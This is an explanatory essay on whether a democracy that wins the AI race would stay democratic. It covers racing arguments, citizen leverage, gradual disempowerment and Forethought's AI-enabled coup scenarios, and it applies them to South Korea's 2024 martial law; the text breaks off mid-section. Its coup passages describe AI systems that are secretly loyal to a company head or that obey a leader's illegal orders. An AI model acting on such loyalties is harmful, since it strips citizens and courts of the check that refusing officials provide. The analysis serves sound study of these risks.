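# Would a democracy that wins the AI race remain democratic?

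## What does winning the AI race mean, and why does it matter whether the winner is a democracy?

The AI race is the competition, mainly between the United States and China, to be the first to build artificial intelligence that matches or surpasses people at nearly all mental work. Many American executives and officials say that the United States and its allies must win it. They argue that the winner may gain enormous power over everyone else, and that a democracy would use it far better than a dictatorship would. This argument assumes that a democracy that wins will remain a democracy.

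### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost all mental work about as well as people can. Some definitions are stricter. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) counts a system as AGI only if it is at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive field and can pursue complex goals on its own over long periods. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work.

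Many people expect superintelligence to follow AGI quickly, because AGI could do AI research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the expected path, in which AI systems come to do most of the research, human researchers no longer set the pace, and each generation of AI speeds up work on the next. A country that reached this point slightly before its rivals would keep widening its lead.

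The goal of that path is a decisive advantage, a lead so large that no other state could resist the leader militarily. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would confer this advantage only if it increased military power suddenly, since rivals could keep up with a gradual increase. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, the threat of retaliation that now protects nuclear-armed states from one another.

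People mean different things by winning the AI race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race needs a finish line, which is why nobody speaks of a GDP race, and that a decisive advantage would be that finish line. Anthropic, one of the frontier companies (the few firms that build the most capable AI models), dislikes the word "race" because it implies a finish line. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes a continuing contest in which democracies should try to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. In either case, one government and a handful of companies would hold AI that nobody else has.

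"Democracy" also has two meanings. An electoral democracy chooses its leaders in free, fair and recurring elections. A liberal democracy also has the rule of law, civil liberties, and a legislature and courts that constrain the executive (the head of government and the agencies and armed forces under that person). A country that votes fairly every four years and has a president who ignores court rulings is an electoral democracy but not a liberal one. So a country could win the race, keep holding elections, and still lose much of what made its victory seem desirable.

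### The argument for racing

In 2024, three people from the AI industry made the best-known arguments that democracies must win the AI race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June, with a chapter on the race called *The Free World Must Prevail*. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote an opinion article for the Washington Post in July; *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'* (Ma 2024) reported on it for Fortune. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* in October. All three argue that advanced AI would give its first owner great power and that an autocracy would use this power badly.

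Aschenbrenner makes the boldest claim about power, arguing that a country with superintelligence would have billions of automated scientists and engineers and could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares its advantage to that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, about as many troops as the coalition, and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition had far better technology and won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and over 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a lead of months might be enough if AI research accelerated sharply.

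Iraq had no nuclear weapons, though, so the comparison does not show that the winner could overcome a nuclear deterrent. For that, Aschenbrenner relies on conjecture about future technology: sensors that find the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones that sabotage launchers, and factories that build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning would allow complete domination. Amodei, whose goal is more modest, wants a coalition of democracies to gain "robust military superiority" through a lead that might be temporary at first, and hopes the coalition could make that lead last.

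The advocates say more about what an autocracy would do with such a lead. Altman, in sentences that OODA Loop (2024) reprinted, predicted that authoritarian governments would force companies to hand over user data, find new ways to spy on their own citizens, and build cyberweapons to use against other countries. Aschenbrenner goes much further, imagining millions of robot police, AI systems that check every citizen for dissent, and an army that obeys one leader perfectly. Past dictators had to fear coups and uprisings, but a dictator with such forces might never have to. Amodei explains why he finds this plausible in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). Today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and there are limits to how inhumane people are willing to be, but an autocrat who could use AI instead would not face those limits.

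Democracies might not have to race if the two sides could agree not to build the technology. Aschenbrenner thinks such a treaty would collapse, since either side could gain a huge edge by secretly restarting its program. He would prefer the United States to have a lead of about two years, part of which it could spend making its systems safe. Once it was clearly going to win, it would offer China noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for rules against proliferation. Amodei proposes an "entente strategy", in which democracies secure the supply of chips, scale up quickly, deny chips to adversaries, and offer the benefits of AI to countries that back them. Altman writes that "there is no third option" besides leadership by the United States and its allies or by authoritarian governments.

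Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, set out its logic as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. The numbers only rank the outcomes:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The United States holds back | 3 for each | 0 for the US, 4 for China |
| The United States races | 4 for the US, 0 for China | 2 for each |

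If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. The United States therefore races whatever China does, China reasons the same way, and both get 2 when they could have had 3 if both had held back. The table represents each country as a single player with a single payoff, but Americans in general gain the 4 for winning alone only if whoever controls the AI still answers to them.

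The argument soon reached official documents. In its 2024 report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its July 2025 AI Action Plan and wrote that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". Neither document commits the government to all of Aschenbrenner's argument. The Commission can only recommend, and Katzke and Futerman judged in December 2024 that most policymakers still wanted a general technological lead over China, which does not require a race to superintelligence.

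### The premise that the winner stays democratic

The argument works only if the winning country is still a democracy when it uses its power, which may be years after it entered the race. The advocates spend little time defending this assumption. Altman proposed four steps, on security, infrastructure, trade and investment policy, and international norms, but none of them deals with who would restrain the winning government.

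Aschenbrenner acknowledges that anyone who holds superintelligence will find it hard to resist using it to crush opposition, but he hopes that Americans can rely on "the wisdom of the Framers", who wrote the US Constitution. He defends that hope in *IV. The Project*, a later chapter in which he predicts that the government will end up running AGI development. Courts, laws and norms have checked American governments for hundreds of years, he says, and the military could already seize power if it wanted to.

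This is a serious point with a long record behind it. But one of his examples of a working check is generals who refuse illegal orders, and his imagined dictatorship is so stable because its robot soldiers and police never refuse anything. A democracy that automated its forces in the same way would lose that check. He also admits that hardly anyone has worked out what checks and balances a government AGI project would have.

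In 2024 Amodei wrote that a democratic victory abroad would not settle the contest between democracy and autocracy inside each country. He saw no strong reason to think that AI favors democracy, though he had some hope that it might in a world where democracies led. By January 2026 he was ranking the actors that might use AI to seize or entrench power, with the Chinese Communist Party first, democracies with advanced AI second, and AI companies also on the list. Other writers go further. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a successful American project would probably "undermine the liberal democracy it purports to defend", and *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which accepts that the race is already on, warns that traditional checks and balances "weren't designed for this".

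The premise could fail in three ways. First, the executive could take control. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, another of his 2026 essays, Amodei warns that AI could suddenly confer great power while "routing around existing mechanisms of democratic oversight". His example is an automated drone army that obeys unlawful orders trained human soldiers would be more likely to object to. Amadori and colleagues call such sudden seizures of power "snap coups", which could happen because whoever controlled a superintelligence could subvert the existing political and military authorities.

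A company could also take control. Aschenbrenner thinks it "quite plausible" that, if private firms built superintelligence on their own, individual chief executives would have the power to overthrow the US government. They would not need their employees' cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them by then. Amodei, who runs an AI company, notes that these firms have the datacenters, the expertise and daily contact with a vast number of users, but lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. Aschenbrenner would put the government in charge instead. That lowers the risk from companies but gives the executive branch control of the technology, so the case for his proposal depends on how well the checks on that branch would hold.

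Democratic institutions could also erode without any seizure of power. Political scientists call this backsliding, a decline in the quality of a democracy, usually led by its own elected government. Amodei gives an example of how AI might contribute. He thinks the US government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution. Until recently nobody could have sorted through so many recordings, but AI could transcribe them all and work out the attitudes and loyalties of most citizens. Elections could continue throughout, and nobody could point to a day when a coup happened.

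The winning democracy may also have weakened before it wins. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that some of the safeguards that keep armies and intelligence agencies from turning on their own citizens are "already gradually eroding in some democracies". He did not say which ones, and how far the remark applies to the United States is disputed and depends on how erosion is measured.

A country with decades to go before AGI could hope to repair its institutions first, but the forecasts AI developers published in 2026 leave about two years. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, and Amodei wrote that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is likely if present trends hold for another year or two. On that schedule, the US president who took office in January 2025 would probably still be in power when it arrived, with courts, agencies and laws much like today's.

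## Why might an advantage over other countries become an advantage over one's own citizens?

Courts and elections restrain a government partly because the government needs the people it governs. It depends on soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers, who can all refuse to cooperate, and a ruler who expects them to refuse has a reason to bargain. An AI system able to defeat foreign armies could probably also do much of the work these people do, so the leaders of the country that built it might have little need to bargain with their own citizens.

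### Democracy as a bargain

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the elites of nineteenth-century Europe gave the vote to poor people, who would use it to tax them, because the elites feared revolution. An elite could offer money instead, but the poor had good reason to think the payments would stop once the danger had passed. The vote solved this problem by letting poor voters set the taxes themselves.

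Their model has a rich minority, which starts out in control, and a poor majority, which can revolt. A revolt destroys part of what the rich own and gives the poor the rest. In some years the poor are organized enough to gain from a revolt, and in other years they would gain nothing. When the poor threaten to revolt, the rich can pay them transfers for as long as the threat lasts, or permanently give them the vote.

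Some made-up numbers show how the elite chooses. Suppose that four-fifths of the population is poor, that a poor person earns 1 unit a year and a rich person 16, and that a revolt destroys 60% of the country's wealth. Taxes can take at most half of income, because people would move their wealth out of reach of a higher tax. People also value income a year from now at 90% of the same income today.

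| What happens | Average yearly income of a poor person |
|---|---|
| The elite concedes nothing | 1.0 |
| Transfers during threats, which come in 1 year out of 5 | 1.4 |
| Revolution | 2.0 |
| Transfers during threats, which come in 4 years out of 5 | 2.2 |
| The poor get the vote | 2.5 |

If the poor can rarely threaten a revolt, they receive transfers too rarely to prefer them to a revolution, so the elite has to extend the vote. With these numbers, once a revolt is possible in more than about 63% of years, transfers are frequent enough for the elite to keep power without extending the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this might be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, built a welfare state. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) points out that Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, introduced social insurance in the 1880s while banning the party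 whose supporters he was trying to win over.

If machines did the elite's fighting, a revolt would fail every year and its value in the table would drop from 2 to 0. The poor would do better to accept 1, and the elite would have no reason to offer them either money or the vote. That would be bad for people in autocracies, but the effect on a democracy is less clear, because the model assumes that nobody can take the vote away once people have it. Acemoglu and Robinson defend this assumption by arguing that excluding people becomes harder after they have voted and formed parties. So the effect on an existing democracy depends on whether AI also makes it easier to exclude people.

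There is decent historical evidence that fear of revolution encouraged democratic reform. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* recounts how reforms followed in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands after the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany. *Crisis without Collapse* also cites Aidt and Jensen (2014), who found that extensions of the vote across Europe between 1820 and 1938 tracked signs of revolutionary threat. In Britain, which extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to about 19% in 1927.

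Acemoglu and Robinson accept that other causes also helped extend the vote, especially to women. Elites' values changed, rival factions within the elite looked for new supporters, and the middle class pushed for reform. If democracy rests partly on what people think is right, it might survive even if citizens lost their leverage over the elite, whereas a democracy based only on a bargain would not.

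People can also have leverage because their government needs them, even if they threaten no one. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told the nonprofit 80,000 Hours that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them. In his account, countries that let people own property and run their own lives grew faster than others, so governments had a practical reason to allow these freedoms.

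### What changes when AI does the work

Large undertakings now require many willing people. Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought writes in *Extreme power concentration*, published by 80,000 Hours, that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Leaders of such projects have to convince their staff that the work is at least acceptable, but they would not have to convince an AI workforce. This matters most for armies. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that capable AI and robots would end the link between a country's population and its military power, and that elites would then have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education. He presents this as an unlikely but terrible outcome.

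Human officials can question an order, delay it or leak it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that if AI did much of the administration, policing and judging, citizens would find it harder to criticize the government's decisions, or even understand them. A court or a committee can question a human official, but an AI system's decisions might be too complex for people to review without the help of more AI. Oversight boards could keep meeting but have little real control.

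Workers can win concessions by striking. Dorrell reports in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that Hollywood screenwriters stopped work for nearly five months in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI in scriptwriting, and that American dockworkers later won protection against fully automated equipment. The studios and ports gave way because they still needed these workers. A strike by people whom AI could immediately replace would achieve much less.

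The tax system might change most of all. Taxes on employment provided just over 67% of US government revenue in 2024 and 46% of Britain's, according to Dorrell. If AI did most of the work, governments would have to collect most of their money from AI companies and other owners of capital, so they would depend less on how well ordinary people were doing.

The nearest comparison is oil states. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that oil provides something like 70% of government revenue in the Gulf states, where people have little political representation, and 90% in Equatorial Guinea, where the ruling family treats the state as its own property. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and is a healthy democracy. One explanation is that Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, in which case American institutions might cope with AI too. Another is that 30% is too small a share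 to damage a democracy. If so, Norway's example is not very reassuring, because AI could eventually provide nearly all of a government's revenue. Hadshar takes both explanations seriously, and there are too few oil states to tell which is correct.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to do so. It describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Their governments spend heavily on citizens but give them little say, which is closer to what worries Hadshar. She expects governments to share some of the wealth from AI, but points out that people who live on handouts depend on the state's good intentions, while workers can withhold their labor. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) therefore looks for a way to give people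 leverage like that of workers, as well as a share of the money from a tax on AI services.

All this is still mostly a forecast. Acemoglu said in August 2026 that there was little evidence that AI had been widely adopted beyond coding, and that employment in customer service had barely changed (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*). He also said he did not think liberal democracy could survive if 50 to 70% of people became jobless and felt dispensable.

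### From foreign enemies to domestic opponents

Katzke and Futerman have a shorter argument, which does not depend on jobs or taxes. They take the assumptions that make racing attractive and apply them inside the winning country:

1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive advantage, so that it could defeat even a great power with nuclear weapons.
2. A small number of people would control the system. They might run a company, a government project or part of the national security establishment.
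3. The rest of the country would be no harder to defeat than a foreign great power.
4. These people would therefore have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country, and a coup would be far more likely to succeed.
5. Checks and balances would then work only if the people in control were willing and competent to respect them.

Katzke and Futerman leave the third step implicit. They add that racing makes the danger worse, because a country in a race has to build the system quickly, secretly and without public input.

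The argument takes its first step as an assumption, without defending it, because people who want to race already accept it. The argument therefore works against anyone who thinks that superintelligence could overcome China's nuclear deterrent but that the US Constitution would restrain whoever controlled it. People who reject the first step can avoid the conclusion, but they also give up the strongest reason for racing.

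The third step seems the most doubtful. When a foreign state threatens an American AI project, the whole American government protects it. A project leader who turned against the government would lose that protection, and would still need power stations, as well as technicians and guards who might side with Congress. A superintelligence with its own robots and weapons might not need any of these, but the project would have to get that far first. On the other hand, American citizens have no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, so in that respect they would be easier to defeat than China.

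The second step could also fail if the AI refused some orders. Katzke and Futerman compare this to soldiers refusing illegal orders and say the system would need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions. They doubt that a country in a race would have the time or openness to work out how to give it such principles.

Another reply is that rulers need legitimacy. A coup tends to succeed when soldiers and officials expect everyone else to go along with it, and in an established democracy they usually expect the opposite. But this protection depends on human soldiers and officials. Legitimacy would restrain an army of machines only if their makers had trained them to check whether orders were lawful. Some rulers also need only the appearance of legitimacy, and Hadshar notes that Russia still holds elections.

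Some people go further and argue that superintelligence would end liberal democracy by default, even if a democracy built it and it did exactly what its operators wanted. If the head of the project refused to give up control of it, Congress could pass laws and the president could send troops, but neither could force the project to obey. Democracy would then continue only if that person allowed it. People who hold this view usually see two ways to avoid this. AI could develop slowly and spread widely enough that nobody got so far ahead, or its makers could train it, under public audit, to refuse to violate civil liberties.

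"By default" is probably too strong. One group would have to gain an uncontested lead before anyone else could react, and rival companies, foreign governments and the rest of the American state would all have strong reasons to prevent that. A long, messy struggle in which some democratic institutions survived seems at least as likely.

### If AI arrives gradually

Much of this depends on a sudden leap in military power, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. A leading country might still pull away slowly, but Katzke and Futerman expect that its rivals would anticipate this and could try to steal the technology or attack the project. Gradual progress would therefore give the winner a smaller advantage over other countries. It would also reduce the danger at home, because Congress, the courts, the armed forces and other companies would have time to respond and would have capable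 AI themselves.

But the danger at home might shrink less than the prize. China could keep up with the US government while ordinary Americans fell far behind it. Police drones that would be useless against the Chinese army could easily be strong enough to break up protests. Even gradual automation would reduce the leverage of workers and taxpayers, though more slowly.

If competition left several AI companies in a country with similar systems, each could help stop the others from seizing power. Hadshar's article for 80,000 Hours suggests that companies might end up with similar systems if AI speeds up AI research by less than people expect, so that no company can keep a large lead, or if cheaper ways of improving models let more companies reach the frontier.

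Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, writes that she is skeptical of a single national project on the Manhattan Project model and would prefer an international body that hires several competing developers. Her precedent is Intelsat, an international organization for satellite communications. Several rival projects would make it harder for any one person to take over, but they might not help the public much if their owners wanted similar things. In one of Hadshar's milder scenarios, a fairly broad set of organizations holds power and democratic elections no longer matter very much.

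### Elections that decide less and less

In the future Hadshar describes, Americans still vote, but small groups inside the parties choose the candidates with the help of AI systems. Big technology companies run these systems, which favor candidates the companies like. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete to offer the most generous payments, and voters go along with this because they are getting richer. A small group of oligarchs decides on foreign policy and investment and influences what people read and believe.

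Even without biased candidates, elections could matter less if AI caused very rapid change. Hadshar suggests that elections every few years might then come too late to influence the most important decisions. A president and a few companies could make choices with permanent effects, such as which systems to build and who may use them, long before the next vote.

Duvenaud thinks that governments might also come to see their citizens as a nuisance. If people's only income came from the state, many would become something like full-time activists, because they could only get richer by persuading the government to pay their group more. Politics would become less stable, and governments would have a reason to keep the public out of real decisions. He thinks citizens would most likely lose influence gradually, and then more quickly through something like a coup, once the military relied heavily on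 machines and people had lost touch with the state.

Qureshi objected in the interview that people already have political rights for reasons other than their economic value. Retired and unemployed people can vote, and governments in rich democracies mostly look after them. Hadshar agreed that values matter but did not want to rely on them. Only a minority of the world's people live in democracies, she said, and AI could change people's beliefs quickly and in strange ways as it writes more of what they read.

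Retired people are a good example, but they show only that a society in which most adults work will support those who don't. Retired people once paid taxes, and workers who expect to retire have a reason to protect them. Nobody has seen what happens when hardly anyone works, so Hadshar's scenario is more a plausible story than a prediction backed by evidence.

AI could also make citizens more powerful, which Duvenaud calls the biggest reason for hope. An AI adviser that served its user's interests could explain what a policy would do, warn that a proposal would weaken voting rights, and help people "tame our government". Hadshar adds that AI could make direct democracy easier by combining the preferences of many people. She would like the public to have AI tools for checking facts and making forecasts, and legislators, judges and investigative journalists to have the best AI available, so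 that the executive branch is not alone in having it.

Good advice may not be enough, because people can all see a problem coming and still fail to act together. Duvenaud gives the example of an approaching world war, in which each side's efforts to protect itself can make war more likely. He also doubts that governments would let everyone have an AI that was fully on their side. Most people agree that AI should not help terrorists build bombs, but a government might also object to AI that was very good at organizing protests against the government. Officials would then have AI that did whatever they asked, while everyone else would have a restricted civilian version.

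AI companies already use some models internally without releasing them, according to Hadshar's article, and she expects access to the best systems to become more limited if their abilities become more dangerous or competition weakens. Congress, the courts and newspapers would probably have to get their AI from the companies they are supposed to scrutinize, so they would also need a way to check that it was not secretly favoring its maker.

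## Could a head of government use AI to escape constitutional limits?

A constitution restrains a president or prime minister mainly through the officials, judges and soldiers who can refuse to go along. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines what might happen if AI did the jobs of the officials and soldiers. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design and can control robots able to replace soldiers. AI could do much less than this when they wrote in April 2025, but they noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought such AI plausible within five or ten years.

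An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group, or one person, that relies on AI instead of the many human supporters earlier plotters needed. "AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power" describes three developments that would make one more likely. AI systems might openly obey a single leader, they might be secretly loyal to someone such as the head of the company that built them, or a few people might keep the most capable AI to themselves. Secret loyalty is mostly a danger from AI companies. Open obedience to one leader, which the paper calls singular loyalty, is the most direct danger from a head of government, who has the authority to ask for it.

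### Singular loyalty

AI systems have singular loyalty if they obey one leader rather than the law or the institution they work for. A president who wants loyal human staff has to find them, win them over and keep them from changing their minds, and most people will refuse some things. Whoever trains an AI system decides whose instructions it puts first, and every copy behaves in much the same way. A leader who wanted to staff a ministry or a brigade with loyal copies would only have to persuade whoever trains the system.

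Forethought does not expect this to happen by default. Armies and governments would face pressure to use AI that follows the law, and outsiders would examine these systems closely. But leaders would push for AI that obeys them, often for ordinary reasons. Any president would like officials who carry out policy promptly, and a president who is also commander in chief can reasonably argue that military robots should obey presidential orders.

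The rules are also hard to write. Laws, orders and ethical standards can conflict, and in a constitutional crisis a court and a president may disagree about what the law is. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys robots to replace its soldiers because of tension with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots obey him, and in the rush their makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. In some situations the robots will therefore carry out an illegal order, even if nobody was planning a coup when they entered service.

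In another scenario, a popular president orders AI into every part of the executive branch, where it prioritizes presidential directives with only minimal legal checks. The press objects and officials resign in protest, but the courts let it go ahead. Resignations on that scale would normally hurt a president, who can't govern with empty offices, but here the AI can fill the vacancies.

### Taking power by force

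By Forethought's count, coups by soldiers or other elites succeeded more than 200 times between 1950 and 2010. But mature democracies rarely have them, largely because soldiers there expect one another to stay loyal. Davidson explained why that expectation matters in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with the podcaster Filan. He drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, in which Singh argues that soldiers want above all to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to convince everyone that they have already won. They capture a radio station, announce that the generals support them, and hope that nobody contradicts them. A minority of the army can succeed this way if the majority does nothing.

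An AI force that obeyed one person would give a plotter the active minority a coup needs, without having to persuade anyone. Davidson thinks that a tenth of a country's military AI systems might be enough if the rest were built to stay out of any chaotic constitutional crisis. A rule that military robots should do nothing when in doubt may seem cautious, but it would help whoever moved first.

Davidson also thinks a US president who attempted a coup today would get very little help from the armed forces, because American soldiers are strongly loyal to the Constitution. But he suspects current law might allow manufacturers to program military robots simply to obey the commander in chief.

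### Taking power by legal steps

Elected leaders can also remove the limits on their power one at a time. They appoint loyalists to the courts, get supporters into the legislature and change the law to give themselves more authority, until nobody can stop them. Political scientists call backsliding that goes this far an executive coup or self-coup. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, a healthy democracy for decades that most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. He thinks established democracies are much less secure against self-coups than against military coups.

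AI could help a head of government escape constitutional limits by replacing officials who might question or leak an order. Forethought worries most about replacing officials in bodies that exist to check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

AI could also let a government use legal powers that it now lacks the staff to use fully. Suppose a tax agency can investigate 10,000 people a year, which is enough to cover serious suspects but not the million people who gave money to the opposition. With AI, it could examine all million, find that many had made some mistake on a form, and prosecute the ones the government disliked. Each prosecution might be lawful by itself, and a judge who saw only one of them might find nothing wrong.

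Courts could also fall behind. Suppose they can hear 10,000 challenges to government orders a year, and people challenge one order in ten. The courts could then keep up with 100,000 orders a year. If AI allowed agencies to issue a million, the courts would need ten years to hear the challenges to a single year's orders, which is longer than two presidential terms. Judges can block a whole policy with one ruling, so the backlog would matter most when each order rested on different facts. Courts could also use AI, if they had systems as good as the government's.

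Davidson considers that condition very important. Executive coups usually involve years of maneuvering between a leader and the opposition, and better advice on strategy, law and persuasion could decide who wins.

A leader might combine the two methods, using legal steps to weaken the courts and legislature and keeping an obedient force in reserve in case either resisted.

### South Korea's failed martial law

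On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea, which had been a democracy since 1987. The opposition controlled the National Assembly, and Yoon accused it of paralyzing his government and working with North Korean communists. His martial law commander then banned all political activity, including the Assembly's. The constitution allows martial law in a war or a comparable emergency, but the president must lift it if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members vote to end it. To keep martial law in force, Yoon therefore had to stop 151 lawmakers from meeting.

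Yoon's defense minister had objected when Yoon raised the idea of martial law in the spring. In September Yoon replaced him with Kim Yong-hyun, who had gone to the same high school as Yoon and supported the plan. The cabinet did not stop Yoon either. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) reports that he called 11 members to his office shortly before the broadcast, and that several later testified that he had only informed them of his decision. The law required the prime minister and the other ministers concerned to sign the declaration, but Yoon went ahead without their signatures.

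But Yoon needed many more people below the cabinet. The national police chief, whom he telephoned six times, ordered officers to close the Assembly grounds, so some lawmakers had to climb fences and others never got in. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, at least 280 special forces soldiers came by helicopter, and some smashed windows to enter the building. Other troops went to the election commission because Yoon suspected fraud in the election his party had lost that April.

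Many people also refused or stalled:

- The command that controls the restricted airspace over Seoul turned down the helicopters' requests for 43 minutes, because nobody would explain the purpose of the flights.
- The head of the special forces, Kwak Jong-keun, said that he had defied an order to drag lawmakers out because it was clearly illegal, as Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024) reported. He also kept live ammunition away from individual soldiers.
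- Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who also had orders to remove lawmakers, told troops on their way to the Assembly to wait on the far side of a bridge.
- The deputy head of the intelligence service refused to help arrest politicians. The police chief who had closed the Assembly said that he ignored a request to track politicians' locations.
- Some counterintelligence officers on their way to seize the election commission's servers stopped to eat instant noodles at a convenience store. The Korea Times' *Some officers, soldiers resisted martial law orders in their own ways* (2024) adds that a general had allegedly beaten a major who questioned the mission.

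Soldiers broke into the Assembly building at 12:36 a.m., and staff held them off with furniture and fire extinguishers. The lawmakers opened their session at 12:48, and at 1:02 all 190 who had got in voted to end martial law. Troops started to leave nine minutes later, but Yoon did not agree to lift martial law until 4:26.

The soldiers had only 26 minutes inside the Assembly building before the vote. Without the argument over airspace, they might have entered when fewer lawmakers had arrived and had more than an hour. In April 2025 the Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office. It held that the Assembly had been able to vote so quickly because of citizens' resistance and the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*.

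Some of the individual stories are less certain because they often come from officers who wanted to avoid prison or from opposition politicians. Colonel Cho received a state decoration for refusing illegal orders, but in August 2026 prosecutors indicted him for taking part in the insurrection. The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* reports the prosecutors' claim that he sent troops toward the Assembly and did not promptly withdraw them after being ordered to remove lawmakers. Cho's lawyers reply that he thought it was a surprise counter-terrorism drill and deliberately held back. An earlier special prosecutor had accepted that he was passive or had refused. Poor planning also helped the Assembly, since the order to clear the chamber came only as the session was starting. But the court had no reason to flatter the army, and GIGA, a German research institute, also concludes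 that slow mobilization gave the lawmakers time.

### The same night with AI in the same posts

If AI systems that obeyed only the president had held these posts, most of the refusals would have disappeared.

| Who | What they did in 2024 | What AI loyal to the president would do |
|---|---|---|
| Airspace controllers | Delayed the helicopters for 43 minutes | Clear the flights at once |
| Special forces | Avoided violence, and their commander defied the order to drag out lawmakers | Clear the chamber |
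| Counterintelligence officers | Stalled on the way to the servers | Seize the servers |
| Intelligence and police chiefs | Refused to locate or arrest politicians | Find and detain them |
| Cabinet ministers | Did not sign the declaration | No change, since Yoon ignored them |
| Lawmakers, staff and citizens | Climbed fences, built barricades and voted | No change in what they do, but much less chance of success |

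If robots had replaced the soldiers, the lawmakers and the crowd would still have been human, but their success depended on the soldiers' restraint. Special forces willing to hurt people could have got past the furniture and fire extinguishers. The vote also depended on the soldiers, who treated it as a reason to leave. Robots loyal to Yoon would have stayed in the building at 1:11, leaving the Assembly with a valid resolution and nobody to enforce it.

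The plan itself might also have been better with an AI force. Yoon could not tell most of his officers what he was doing, because some would have leaked it. Units prepared for what they thought was a mission concerning North Korea, and many soldiers learned of martial law from the news. An AI force could have received the whole plan weeks earlier with little risk of a leak.

People were not a reliable check either. The police closed the Assembly on their chief's orders. Weeks later, Kim reports, members of the presidential security service helped Yoon resist arrest. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) describes an operation before the declaration that sent drones into North Korea to provoke a response and create a pretext for martial law. The officer in charge of the drone unit could have refused but did not. AI that put the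 law above the president might have done better than these people.

An AI system would have had to recognize that the orders were illegal, though. South Korean presidents can lawfully declare martial law, and an order to guard the Assembly during an emergency could look legitimate for the first hour. If Colonel Cho really thought he was in a drill, an AI system with the same false information could have made the same mistake. Some people in Seoul were fooled and others were suspicious, but copies of one AI system would probably all be fooled together.

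The courts could punish Yoon only because the coup had failed. The Supreme Court has upheld a seven-year sentence in one case, and an appeals court is due to rule on his life sentence for insurrection on January 26, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026).

### Surveillance and official data in the United States

The US government is using AI to monitor some people and is linking records that agencies used to keep separate. In March 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to give designated federal officials access to all their unclassified records. The order also sought data from state programs that receive federal money. Its stated purpose was to find waste and fraud.

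Most of the concrete cases come from immigration enforcement. In March 2025, State Department officials told reporters that they were using AI to search the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students for apparent support for Hamas. In April, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agreed to pay about $30 million to Palantir, a data-analysis company, for a system that helps officials choose whom to deport and track who has left. The same month, the tax authority agreed to give ICE the addresses of some people it wanted to deport. The acting head of the tax authority resigned soon afterwards, but the agreement went ahead. In November, a federal judge blocked the data sharing.

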